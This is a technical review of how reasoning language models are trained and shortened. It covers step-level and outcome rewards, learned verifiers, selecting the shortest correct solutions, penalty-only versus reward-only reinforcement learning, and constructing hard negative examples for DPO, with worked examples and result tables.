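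There is also direct evidence that step-level supervision improves reasoning. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers needs fewer labels but often produces unreliable working, while step-level supervision made errors in the working much rarer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that step-level labels outperformed final-answer labels in mathematics. Both results depend on expensive human judgements of the steps.

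Scores that take fewer resources to produce are less dependable. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites a benchmark on which trained PRMs did worse than ordinary language models prompted to judge the steps when the problems differed from the PRMs' training data. Scoring in finer detail can also give worse results. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which trains agents over many turns, scoring every token worked less well than scoring every step, probably because the token scores were noisier.

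One compromise uses step scores early and drops them later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos with rewards for both the outcome and the process. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this decline. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 with the outcome reward alone, so the early step scores brought almost no lasting gain on those tasks.

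### Guarantees for learned verifiers

A policy in training keeps producing text unlike the examples its grader learned from. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study what can be proved about a verifier that faces such changes. Their verifier reads a problem and the steps so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. After each solution, an expert points out the first wrong step, and the verifier updates. The solutions may come in any order and from any source.

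The researchers treat false positives and false negatives separately, calling them soundness and completeness errors. They prove the exact minimum number of total mistakes a verifier can make if it may accept only a set number of wrong steps. To see the trade-off, suppose solutions contain 100 unfamiliar kinds of step, one of them invalid. A verifier that may never accept a wrong step has to reject each kind until the expert approves it, which can produce 99 false negatives. A verifier that may accept one wrong step can accept everything until the expert points out the invalid kind, so it makes only one mistake.

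Such a verifier can turn a weak model into a much stronger system. Suppose a model writes a correct next step 20% of the time and a solution needs ten steps. Without a verifier, it completes the solution about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each attempt at a step and the model can try each step up to 20 times, it succeeds about 89% of the time. With an imperfect verifier, a false negative usually leads to another attempt, whereas a false positive leaves an error in the solution that later steps build on. Balcan and colleagues therefore put more weight on avoiding false positives.

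The proofs assume that the correct verifier belongs to a known class of candidates and that the expert's labels are right. They cover a model that generates solutions with a verifier's help, but not a policy trained to maximize the verifier's score. The expert also has to respond to the text the system actually produces. Training instead on a fixed record of earlier solutions can make false positives more frequent by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class. A single unnecessary rejection can lead the model to write steps that aren't in the record, and the verifier may miss errors in them. For some uses, a small set of complete, correct solutions to each problem can replace the expert.

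The basic guarantee also covers only whether each step is valid given the previous steps, not whether it makes progress towards the solution. A response made up entirely of true restatements therefore passes at every step. Balcan and colleagues say that ruling out such responses requires further assumptions about the expert.

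## Choosing which correct solutions to train on

Developers can also influence length by choosing which correct solutions a model imitates, without using a length reward or a learned grader. The usual method is rejection sampling. A model attempts each problem several times, a verifier discards the wrong answers, a script removes duplicates, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the rest. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) lists STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM among the earlier versions of this method. These repeat the cycle, with each trained model writing the solutions for the next round.

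When a model trains on its own solutions, it learns only from how they are selected, because training on all of them would leave it unchanged on average. If it trains on every accepted solution, the first update follows the policy gradient for a reward of 1 if a solution is accepted and 0 if not. A further rule, such as keeping only the shortest accepted solution, acts like an extra reward. The check usually covers only the final answer, so accepted solutions can contain bad steps, and Amrith Setlur and colleagues found that training on correct solutions alone can reinforce these steps.

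### One easy problem and one hard one

Suppose a model attempts the problem about multiples of 3 and 4 eight times. Five responses reach the correct answer, 492, using 300, 500, 500, 900 and 2,700 tokens, and the two 500-token responses are identical. The other three are wrong and use 1,100, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Discarding the wrong responses and the duplicate leaves four solutions. On a harder problem, one of eight attempts is correct, and it uses 6,000 tokens.

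| Solutions kept per problem | Length for the easy problem | Average length of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 1,100 on average | 3,550 |
| The shortest | 300 | 3,150 |
| The longest | 2,700 | 4,350 |
| All | 1,100 on average | 2,080 |

Keeping a random correct solution teaches the model to write as it usually does when it succeeds. Its correct solutions are already shorter than its average of 1,750 tokens over all eight attempts, because the wrong responses were longer. Keeping the shortest correct solution teaches the model to leave out whatever the longer ones contained, including checks that might have caught a mistake. Keeping the longest teaches it to include those checks, but also to take detours.

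Keeping all four correct solutions to the easy problem teaches the model the same length for that problem as keeping one at random, but the easy problem now supplies four training examples and the hard one only one. The training set therefore has the lowest average length of all the options, even though the selection didn't favor short solutions. Developers can avoid this imbalance by keeping the same number of solutions for every problem.

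### Training on the shortest correct solution

Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 solutions to each training question in GSM8K and MATH and kept the shortest correct one. They used five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of which wrote long chains of thought. Fine-tuning on the selected solutions shortened responses by about 12% on average, with little change in accuracy.

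Shortening the solutions further by drawing more samples takes a lot of compute, because length falls only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Munkhbat and colleagues therefore also sampled with a prompt that contained eight concise solutions written by GPT-4o, and took the shortest correct solution from the two sets of 16 samples. On GSM8K, average length fell from 242 to 153 tokens and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.9%. On MATH, average length fell from 480 to 364 tokens and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.4%.

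Fine-tuning on short human-written solutions did more harm. It cut GSM8K responses to 128 tokens but lowered accuracy to 65.7%, and MATH accuracy fell to 33.9%. The models may have lost accuracy because they were imitating an unfamiliar style, or because the human solutions left out steps the models needed.

Munkhbat and colleagues chose the shortest solution to each question, because picking the shortest solutions from the whole pool would have left out the hard questions. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that the shortest correct response gets longer as problems get harder, so choosing it for each problem leaves room for longer solutions where they are needed. In line with this, the trained models' responses shortened most, by 20% to 40%, on the two easiest levels of MATH.

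Lorup applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model that averaged 16,000 tokens per response on a mixed set of 498 problems. In each of two rounds, the model attempted about 3,000 problems four times each, with a limit of roughly 8,000 tokens, and Lorup kept the two shortest correct solutions to each problem. Lorup also included correct solutions that the model wrote after reading its four attempts, which made up 9% of the training examples. The rounds used 4,230 and 4,690 examples. On 8,983 new problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the resulting model, Concise-9B, generated 34% fewer tokens than the original and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%.

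To see what the training had removed, Lorup interrupted responses every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer. An answer counted as settled once every later interruption gave the same one. In the original model, 54% of thinking tokens on hard problems came after the answer had settled. On two of the test sets, 86% of the tokens that Concise-9B saved came from this part of the response. Stopping the original model when three successive answers agreed worked much worse. It lowered the model's score on the hard problems by 9.2 points, because the model often revised an answer that had looked stable.

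The drawback of the training appeared only with a larger token limit. When responses could run to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, 15 of them from mathematics competitions. The training examples had all ended within about 8,000 tokens, so they included no successful solutions as long as such problems can require.

The experiment does not show how much of the saving came from choosing the shortest solutions. The token limit and the removal of wrong answers also favour short responses, and Lorup did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen correct solutions. The saving also depends on the starting model. The same procedure shortened responses by only 1% to 4% for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much less. Lorup's explanation is that selection can shorten responses only to the extent that a model's own correct solutions vary in length.

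### Checking the answers of a stronger teacher

Many small reasoning models learn from the solutions of a stronger model, called a teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, studied this kind of training in more than 1,000 experiments. They changed one step of data preparation at a time. For each change, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and scored the resulting model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

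To compare ways of filtering solutions, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from what remained. The results for mathematical training data were:

| Answers kept | Mathematics benchmarks | All eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 64.8% | 41.6% |
| Shortest | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| English only | 63.1% | 41.1% |
| Accepted by a GPT model as correct | 61.4% | 40.0% |
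| No long paragraphs | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| All 63,200 | 65.6% | 41.9% |

In mathematics, choosing the shortest answers made no clear difference, given standard errors of about one point. Filtering for correctness did worse than choosing at random. DeepSeek had removed mixed languages and long paragraphs from R1's own training data, but neither filter helped here, and removing long paragraphs lowered the average programming score from 14.9% to 5.7%. In programming and science, other filters scored highest, including one that kept the eight longest answers to each science question. None was clearly better than using every answer.

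Rejection sampling depends on checking correctness, but there are three reasons the check may not have helped here. A teacher's solutions contain methods that the student lacks, so even an unfiltered set can improve the student. A response with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps. A correctness filter also removes more solutions to hard problems, where the teacher fails more often, and losing those solutions may hurt the student more than removing wrong answers helps it.

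The choice of teacher mattered more than any of these filters. The student averaged 71.6% on the mathematics benchmarks with QwQ-32B as the teacher, compared with 64.8% with R1 and 49.0% with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet R1 outscored QwQ-32B on several of the benchmarks, by 23 points on one set of science and mathematics questions, so a teacher's own score is a poor predictor of its student's score. The teachers' solutions may also have differed in length and style, and the experiment didn't separate these effects.

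Guha and colleagues also varied how many answers they collected for each question while keeping the size of the dataset fixed. Training on 16 answers per question worked about as well as training on one, even though the dataset then had fewer questions. Since they could collect more answers without finding new questions, they used 16 per question in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it reached 53.3% on AIME 2025.

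Filtering can also reduce variety. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, reports that performance fell when its developers filtered by difficulty and when they removed very short solutions. They attribute the drops to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples. The filtered sets were also smaller, which may have contributed.

### Long solutions or hard problems

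Some of the best-known reasoning datasets are small and deliberately difficult. The s1 dataset, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, contains 1,000 problems selected from 59,029 for quality, difficulty and diversity, with solutions generated by a Gemini model. LIMO is similar in size and also favours challenging problems. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so the success of these datasets doesn't show whether the difficulty of the problems or the length of the solutions is responsible.

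Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the effect of solution length from that of problem difficulty. They built two datasets with the same number of examples and similar solution lengths. One contained problems made up of several easy sub-questions, and the other contained single, complex problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on the easy sub-questions and 10% after training on the complex problems. In a second comparison, each example in the easier set consisted of two unrelated problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% with either set. The gap between 10% and 13.3% is one problem out of 30, so these tests could have missed a moderate benefit from difficulty.

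They next grouped problems of the same difficulty by solution length (about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens) and trained the larger model on 300 examples from each group. Accuracy on MATH500 rose with each increase in length, from 87.6% to nearly 93%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 56.9% to over 63%. The model trained on the longest solutions also wrote about twice as much as the one trained on the shortest.

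This result doesn't establish that a longer solution to a given problem is better training material. The four groups contained different problems, and a problem that takes 12,000 tokens probably involves more steps than one that takes 1,500, even if both have the same difficulty rating. The longest group also contained eight times as much training text. In the sets that join two problems, neither solution is longer than before, so any benefit comes from more reasoning per example.

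Hassid and colleagues generated several solutions to every question in the s1 dataset. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions, using either the shortest solution to each, the longest or a random one. Training on the shortest solutions gave shorter reasoning and higher accuracy, while training on the longest made the models reason for longer without a significant gain in accuracy. Shorter solutions to the same question are more often correct, so the short set may have contained fewer mistakes, which could explain part of its advantage.

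Guha and colleagues' results fit the same distinction. One of their best methods for selecting questions was to have a language model answer every question and keep those with the longest answers. Filtering mathematics questions by answer length improved average results by 4% over random selection, and filtering programming questions by estimated difficulty improved them by 6%. Yet choosing among R1's answers by length made little difference in mathematics. Long solutions therefore seem to help mainly because they belong to problems that take many steps, and there is little evidence that training on a longer solution to the same problem helps more.

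### Problems that the model can sometimes solve

Hard problems are useful with a teacher that can solve them. In self-training, a problem that the model never solves supplies nothing to imitate. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct solution in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that solves a problem half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, the chance is only 19%, rising to 56% with sixteen attempts. The hardest problems remain underrepresented even when developers keep one solution per problem. Lorup's extra solutions, which the model wrote after reading its own attempts, partly address this, because he kept the correct ones for every problem on which the attempts disagreed or were mostly wrong.

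In reinforcement learning, a problem the model never solves gives GRPO no reward signal and gives PPO only penalties. Fatemi and colleagues saw responses grow longer under those penalties. Wu and colleagues found that, under a length limit, training only on hard problems led to collapse, while training on easier ones worked well. Datasets built with a strong teacher, by contrast, favor difficult problems.

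Some training methods therefore select problems that the model solves only some of the time, so they choose harder problems as the model improves. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two such methods produced longer responses during training on MATH than random selection did. These lengths are averages over the selected problems, so they can rise even if the model writes no more on any particular problem. A third method dropped problems that the model had fully solved but kept those it could not solve. Under this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses lengthened sharply late in training.

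### A short second phase of training

Fatemi and colleagues propose a two-phase training procedure based on the effect of problem choice. The first phase uses difficult problems to improve the model's reasoning, and they expect responses to grow longer because most answers are wrong. The second uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally, so that the rewards favour shorter correct responses. They suggest that developers can treat an existing reasoning model as the result of the first phase and carry out only the second.

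For the second phase, they used eight problems from the hardest level of MATH and trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with PPO, setting λ to 0.95. The model wrote eight responses to each problem in every cycle. A correct answer in a box earned +1, a wrong one −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer −1. Training took fewer than 60 steps, or about 19 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. The larger model's results were:

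| Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, responses became 40% shorter for the larger model and 54% shorter for the smaller one. Both models lost a little accuracy on each mathematics benchmark and gained on MMLU-STEM, which has multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The penalty for leaving out the box may explain some of that gain, if the original models had often failed to give their choice in the expected format.

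The researchers measured response length and accuracy throughout training, then chose to report checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy. Another run stopped at a fixed step might therefore give a less favourable balance. They also trained the smaller model on eight MATH problems with GRPO. Response length fell at first while accuracy held steady or improved, but both fluctuated in the second half of training. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to the loss of a reward signal once the model solves every problem.

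The second phase also made the smaller model less dependent on random sampling. When the model always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70% before the training to 81% after it. The original model had already scored 84.3% with ordinary sampling, so the training mostly removed a weakness that appeared when the model always chose the most likely token.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the first phase separately, on models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Training on four MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 33.5% to 63.1%. This work does not test the two phases in sequence, because that model did not go through the second phase and the R1-Distill models had learned long reasoning by imitating R1, without reinforcement learning of their own. The experiments do show that training on a few solvable problems can shorten reasoning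 learned by imitation.

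## What penalising wrong answers does

Supervised training on accepted solutions ignores wrong responses, but reinforcement learning also makes them less likely. The GRPO update for one problem combines both effects. If k of the G responses are correct, the update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. Here s̄₊ is the average change to the model's parameters that makes the correct responses more likely, s̄₋ is the same for the wrong responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Researchers have trained models with only one of the two parts. Penalties alone seem unpromising, because the model never gets a right answer to imitate, yet they can raise accuracy.

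### Where the lost probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token v a score z_v, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The log-probability of a token y is therefore z_y minus the logarithm of the sum. Its derivative is 1 − π_y with respect to the token's own logit and −π_v with respect to any other. A penalty of step size η moves the logits the opposite way:

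$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\quad(v\neq y)$$

Suppose a model is choosing among three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training penalizes the first with a step size of 1. The first logit falls by 0.4, and the others rise by 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The second answer receives 87% of the probability the first one lost, although it started with only 75% of the probability outside the first answer. If the second answer is correct, the model has become more likely to give it even though it never produced it in training.

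If the third answer is the right one, its probability rises only from 10% to 12%, and a second wrong answer is now as likely as the first. If all three are wrong, the penalty only shifts probability from one wrong answer to others. Penalties alone therefore work only if the model already gives a right answer a reasonable probability.

The effect on variety depends on which answer training penalizes. Penalizing the third answer instead gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, so the most likely answer gains probability and even the second one loses some. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) report both effects in real training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*: heavier penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and heavier penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it.

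The factor 1 − π_y also reduces the penalty on tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. A token with a probability of 99% loses only 0.01 from its logit, so penalties barely affect the ordinary grammar in a wrong response.

### Training with rewards or penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight responses each. In one version, correct responses received +1 and training ignored the wrong ones. In another, wrong responses received −1 and training ignored the correct ones. The researchers then drew 256 responses to each test problem from the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

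| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
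| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

The model trained with penalties alone came within two points of the best pass@1 on every test, and it could still solve nearly every MATH problem at least once, as the untrained model could. With rewards alone, it beat the untrained model on a single attempt but did worse on MATH when given four or more. The drop from 96.9% to 91.2% on MATH is the strongest evidence of lost variety. The AIME 2025 results are weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems, and a single problem accounts for the gap between penalties alone and GRPO.

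Entropy followed the same pattern. It stayed near its original level with penalties alone, fell quickly with rewards alone, and fell more slowly with PPO and GRPO.

In theory, the two versions have the same goal, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. With unlimited samples and a loss that isn't divided by length, their first updates would be identical. They differ in practice, where training uses a few samples per problem and several updates per batch.

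Suppose a problem has two right answers, each with a probability of 50%. Rewarding whichever one the model produces, again with a step size of 1, raises that answer's probability to 73%. The model is then more likely to produce it and earn another reward, so random sampling tends to narrow the model's choice and can lead one right answer to crowd out the other. Penalties change neither probability, because both answers are right. Penalizing one of two equally likely wrong answers makes the other more likely, and so more likely to be penalized next, which tends to keep the model's choice broad.

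The result was more striking for Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained with its thinking mode off, although it could already reason well with that mode on. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model in thinking mode. Rewards alone brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023. The model could already reason in the right way, so training only had to make its more common behaviour less likely, as in the favourable case of the three-answer example.

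The researchers also report that accuracy declined when they continued training with penalties alone for hundreds of steps. Keeping the rewards at one-tenth weight prevented this.

### Models that got worse

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with a different training set, DAPO-Math, for 300 steps, using DAPO as the method that learns from both kinds of response. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two distilled R1 models on the DeepScaleR dataset with GRPO. They computed the advantages for each full group, then removed either the correct or the wrong responses from the update. Samineni and colleagues included a penalties-only version in their tests on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

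| Model | Study | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tang and colleagues | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Tang and colleagues | Guessed answers without working | Fluctuated, and produced garbled text |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tang and colleagues | Got worse | Got worse |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mu and colleagues | Fell from 55.3% to 49.2% on AIME 2024 | 54.9%, compared with 54.4% for GRPO |
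| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mu and colleagues | Rose from 28.8% to 34.0% on AIME 2024 | 35.0%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown | Samineni and colleagues | Rose from 0.09% to 53.6% | 0% |

Countdown is the clearest example of the unfavourable case. The base model almost never found a solution, so the probability taken from one wrong answer went to other wrong answers. Both versions had very few problems to train on at first, because training skipped any problem on which all five responses were wrong. Reinforcing the rare correct answers was enough for the model to start learning, but penalising the wrong answers to the same problems was not.

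On GSM8K, penalties alone raised the same model's score from 22.7% to 76.0%, close to GRPO's 78.2%. A smaller model's score rose from 0.07% to 55.3%. It probably started so low because it gave its answers in the wrong format, since a specialized 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started with the same score.

Tang and colleagues explain that continued penalties in training Qwen3-8B-Base kept moving probability away from the likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common enough to spoil the text. The three-answer example doesn't show this because it has only three possible answers, while a real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that are wrong in any given place.

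### Why the studies disagree

The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are the hardest to reconcile. With penalties alone, the model got worse in one study but did about as well as with GRPO in the other. Length of training can't fully explain the difference. Mu and colleagues trained the smaller distilled model on penalties alone for at least 1,700 steps, raising the length limit in three stages. It scored 40.2% on AIME 2024 and averaged 49.0% over ten tests, compared with 40.5% and 47.5% for ordinary GRPO.

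The size of each penalty is a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong response the same −1, and Tang and colleagues' published objective also weights all wrong responses equally. Mu and colleagues kept GRPO's advantages. In a group of eight, a wrong response gets −2.65 if the other seven are correct, −0.38 if only one is correct, and 0 if all eight are wrong. The penalties are therefore strongest on problems where the likely alternative to a wrong answer is a right one. No experiment has isolated this difference, and the studies also used different data. Mu and colleagues selected each version's best checkpoint on validation problems, which would hide any later decline.

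The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement about Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone only matched DAPO on pass@32, and they take this as evidence against a general benefit. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, penalties alone beat GRPO by only about two points on MATH and AIME 2025 at 32 attempts. DAPO is also harder to beat than GRPO on this metric, because its higher upper clipping threshold helps preserve entropy.

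Penalties seem less useful when answers differ in quality instead of being right or wrong. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. On one test set, a language-model judge gave answers an average score of 0.783 after training with rewards alone and 0.544 after training with penalties alone. Training with rewards alone did worse on two automatic measures, one of them word overlap with reference answers. The paper attributes this to narrower, more uniform responses.

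Penalties also had some benefits outside the training task. Mu and colleagues added misleading text to the prompts, such as repeated instructions to add 1 to the final answer. The smaller distilled model averaged 45.4% after training with penalties alone, 42.4% with both penalties and rewards, and 39.7% with rewards alone. The same model fitted the training problems better with rewards alone than with penalties alone.

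### Penalties in ordinary training

A penalty may have a different effect when used alone than when combined with rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this by collecting responses from a fully trained model and returning to its earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate whether the reward and penalty parts of the next update would each make those responses more or less likely.

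When a model was trained with penalties alone to forget information, the penalties steadily moved it towards its final responses, which supports Zhu and colleagues' account of that kind of training. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the model towards its final responses and the penalties partly offset that movement, although Zhu and colleagues had argued that their analysis carries over to both methods. The new measurements suggest that penalties in ordinary training mainly make the model settle more slowly on one kind of response. Settling more slowly can lead to better final responses, so the penalties aren't necessarily wasted.

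This makes the balance between rewards and penalties important. Tang and colleagues varied it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results with rewards weighted half as heavily as penalties. Their method, A3PO, starts by doubling the weight of the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong responses and the least likely fifth in correct ones, then reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. Across three models, A3PO's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's, although the researchers chose the checkpoints using scores on the same benchmarks.

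The software that generates responses and the software that computes updates give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Heavier penalties for wrong answers widened this gap, and a large gap can make training collapse, so the extra weight on those penalties was gradually reduced.

### Shorter with rewards, longer with penalties

Tang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses became steadily shorter when it was trained only with rewards for correct answers, and longer when it was trained only with penalties for wrong ones. With rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base eventually gave only the final answer. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, training on both correct and wrong responses made the wrong ones much longer, while training on correct responses alone did not.

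Dividing the loss by each response's length would produce this pattern by itself. Samineni and colleagues used such a loss, so their result can't separate the two causes. Tang and colleagues built on DAPO, whose length bias is much weaker, so their result suggests that some of the effect has another cause.

Mu and colleagues offer the closest thing to a direct test. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with and without the length bias, then measured how much accuracy each version lost when they cut its responses off at 8,192 tokens:

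| Loss | Test | Points lost, rewards only | Points lost, penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by length | AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Divided by length | AMC 2023 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Length bias removed | AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Length bias removed | AMC 2023 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

A model that loses more accuracy at the length limit presumably writes more long responses. Removing the length bias left 70% to 80% of the gap between the two kinds of training. This is only a rough indication of the effect on length, because the researchers report accuracy rather than length for these runs, and the gaps are small.

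Entropy may explain the rest. A model that keeps several routes to an answer open is more likely to start a new approach than one that has settled on a single route. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that penalties discourage wrong steps without encouraging brevity.

Penalties don't always lengthen responses. With the 8,192-token limit, the original R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 16.0 points on AIME 2024, but the version that Mu and colleagues trained with penalties alone lost only 3.9. They had used the same limit in training and counted unfinished responses as wrong, so the penalties taught the model to finish in time.

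### Groups in which every response is wrong

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response is wrong, and such groups are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 responses per problem and found that about 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and 35% at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with entirely wrong groups and model performance. This correlation doesn't show how much the lost signal matters, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

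*NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward to every group before computing the advantages. In a group of eight wrong responses, each gets an advantage of about −0.33. If one of the eight is correct, its advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and the penalty for each of the others grows from −0.35 to −0.50. When all eight are wrong, the method penalizes them equally, so it helps only if a right answer is among the plausible alternatives. It can also encourage longer responses if the loss is divided by response length, because the group contains no correct response to counteract this.

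Feng and colleagues instead penalize a wrong response more when the model was more confident in it. Their method, called LENS, replaces the reward r with

$$\tilde r=r-(1-r)\,\frac{\pi(o\mid q)}{D(q)-\pi(o\mid q)}$$

where π(o|q) is the probability of response o to question q, and D(q) is 1 if the question has a single correct answer and smaller if it has more. They derive this by treating the policy as a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, and fitting it to the observed verdicts by maximum likelihood.

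If three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and D is 1, their rewards are −1.5, −0.43 and −0.11. GRPO subtracts the mean, −0.68, which leaves −0.82, +0.25 and +0.57. Training therefore makes the two less likely answers more probable, although both are wrong. This encourages exploration but, unlike a uniform penalty, reinforces some errors. The probability of a whole response also falls as the response gets longer, so without a correction for length the method would favour long wrong responses.

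LENS did better than GRPO on MATH at every tested value of k, with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B. The gains were concentrated on the two hardest levels, where groups without a correct response are most common. Confidence is only one way to decide which errors to penalise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that simpler ways of adding wrong solutions often reduced accuracy.

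Giving the model correct solutions written by another model, an alternative to penalising wrong answers, did not help in Mu and colleagues' experiment. They took 2,560 problems that DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview rarely solved and had QwQ-32B write correct solutions. Whenever at most one in eight of the smaller model's responses was right, they replaced some of its responses with QwQ-32B's. On AIME 2024, the resulting model did no better than one that continued ordinary training on the same problems. The researchers suggest that the problems were beyond the model's capacity, even when it was given the solutions.

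## Constructing hard negatives

In the experiments so far, training penalized whatever wrong responses the model happened to write. Developers can also select wrong responses or generate them deliberately. Many look for hard negatives, wrong responses that closely resemble correct ones, because a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would rarely make. Most then use DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The model learns from whatever distinguishes the two responses, which may be the mistake, the layout or the length.

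### Three wrong solutions to one problem

Suppose the task is to find the greatest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 4 and 6. The answer is again 492.

| Solution | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | A number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 12. 12 × 41 = 492 and 12 × 42 = 504, so the answer is 492. |
| Malformed | The same working, but without a box around the final answer |
| Plainly illogical | 498 is divisible by 6. Since 4 is less than 6, 498 is divisible by 4 too, so the answer is 498. |
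| Misapplied theorem | A number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. 24 × 20 = 480 and 24 × 21 = 504, so the answer is 480. |

The last solution misapplies a real theorem. A number divisible by two others is divisible by their product if those two have no common factor, but 4 and 6 share the factor 2.

When both solutions in a pair start with the same text, that text has no effect on the DPO loss because its probability cancels out. Pairing a correct solution with a copy that is missing only the box therefore teaches the model to box its answer rather than to do mathematics, which helps only with a model that often forgets the box.

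The illogical solution differs from the correct one starting with the first word. The model can separate the two by making this kind of response less likely, without learning anything about common multiples. If it rarely wrote such responses anyway, its answers won't change much.

The correct solution and the one with the misapplied theorem both open with "A number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by", so the update starts where the model has to choose between 12 and 24. It also penalizes the multiplications that follow in the wrong solution, although they are correct.

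### Near-misses in multiple-choice tests
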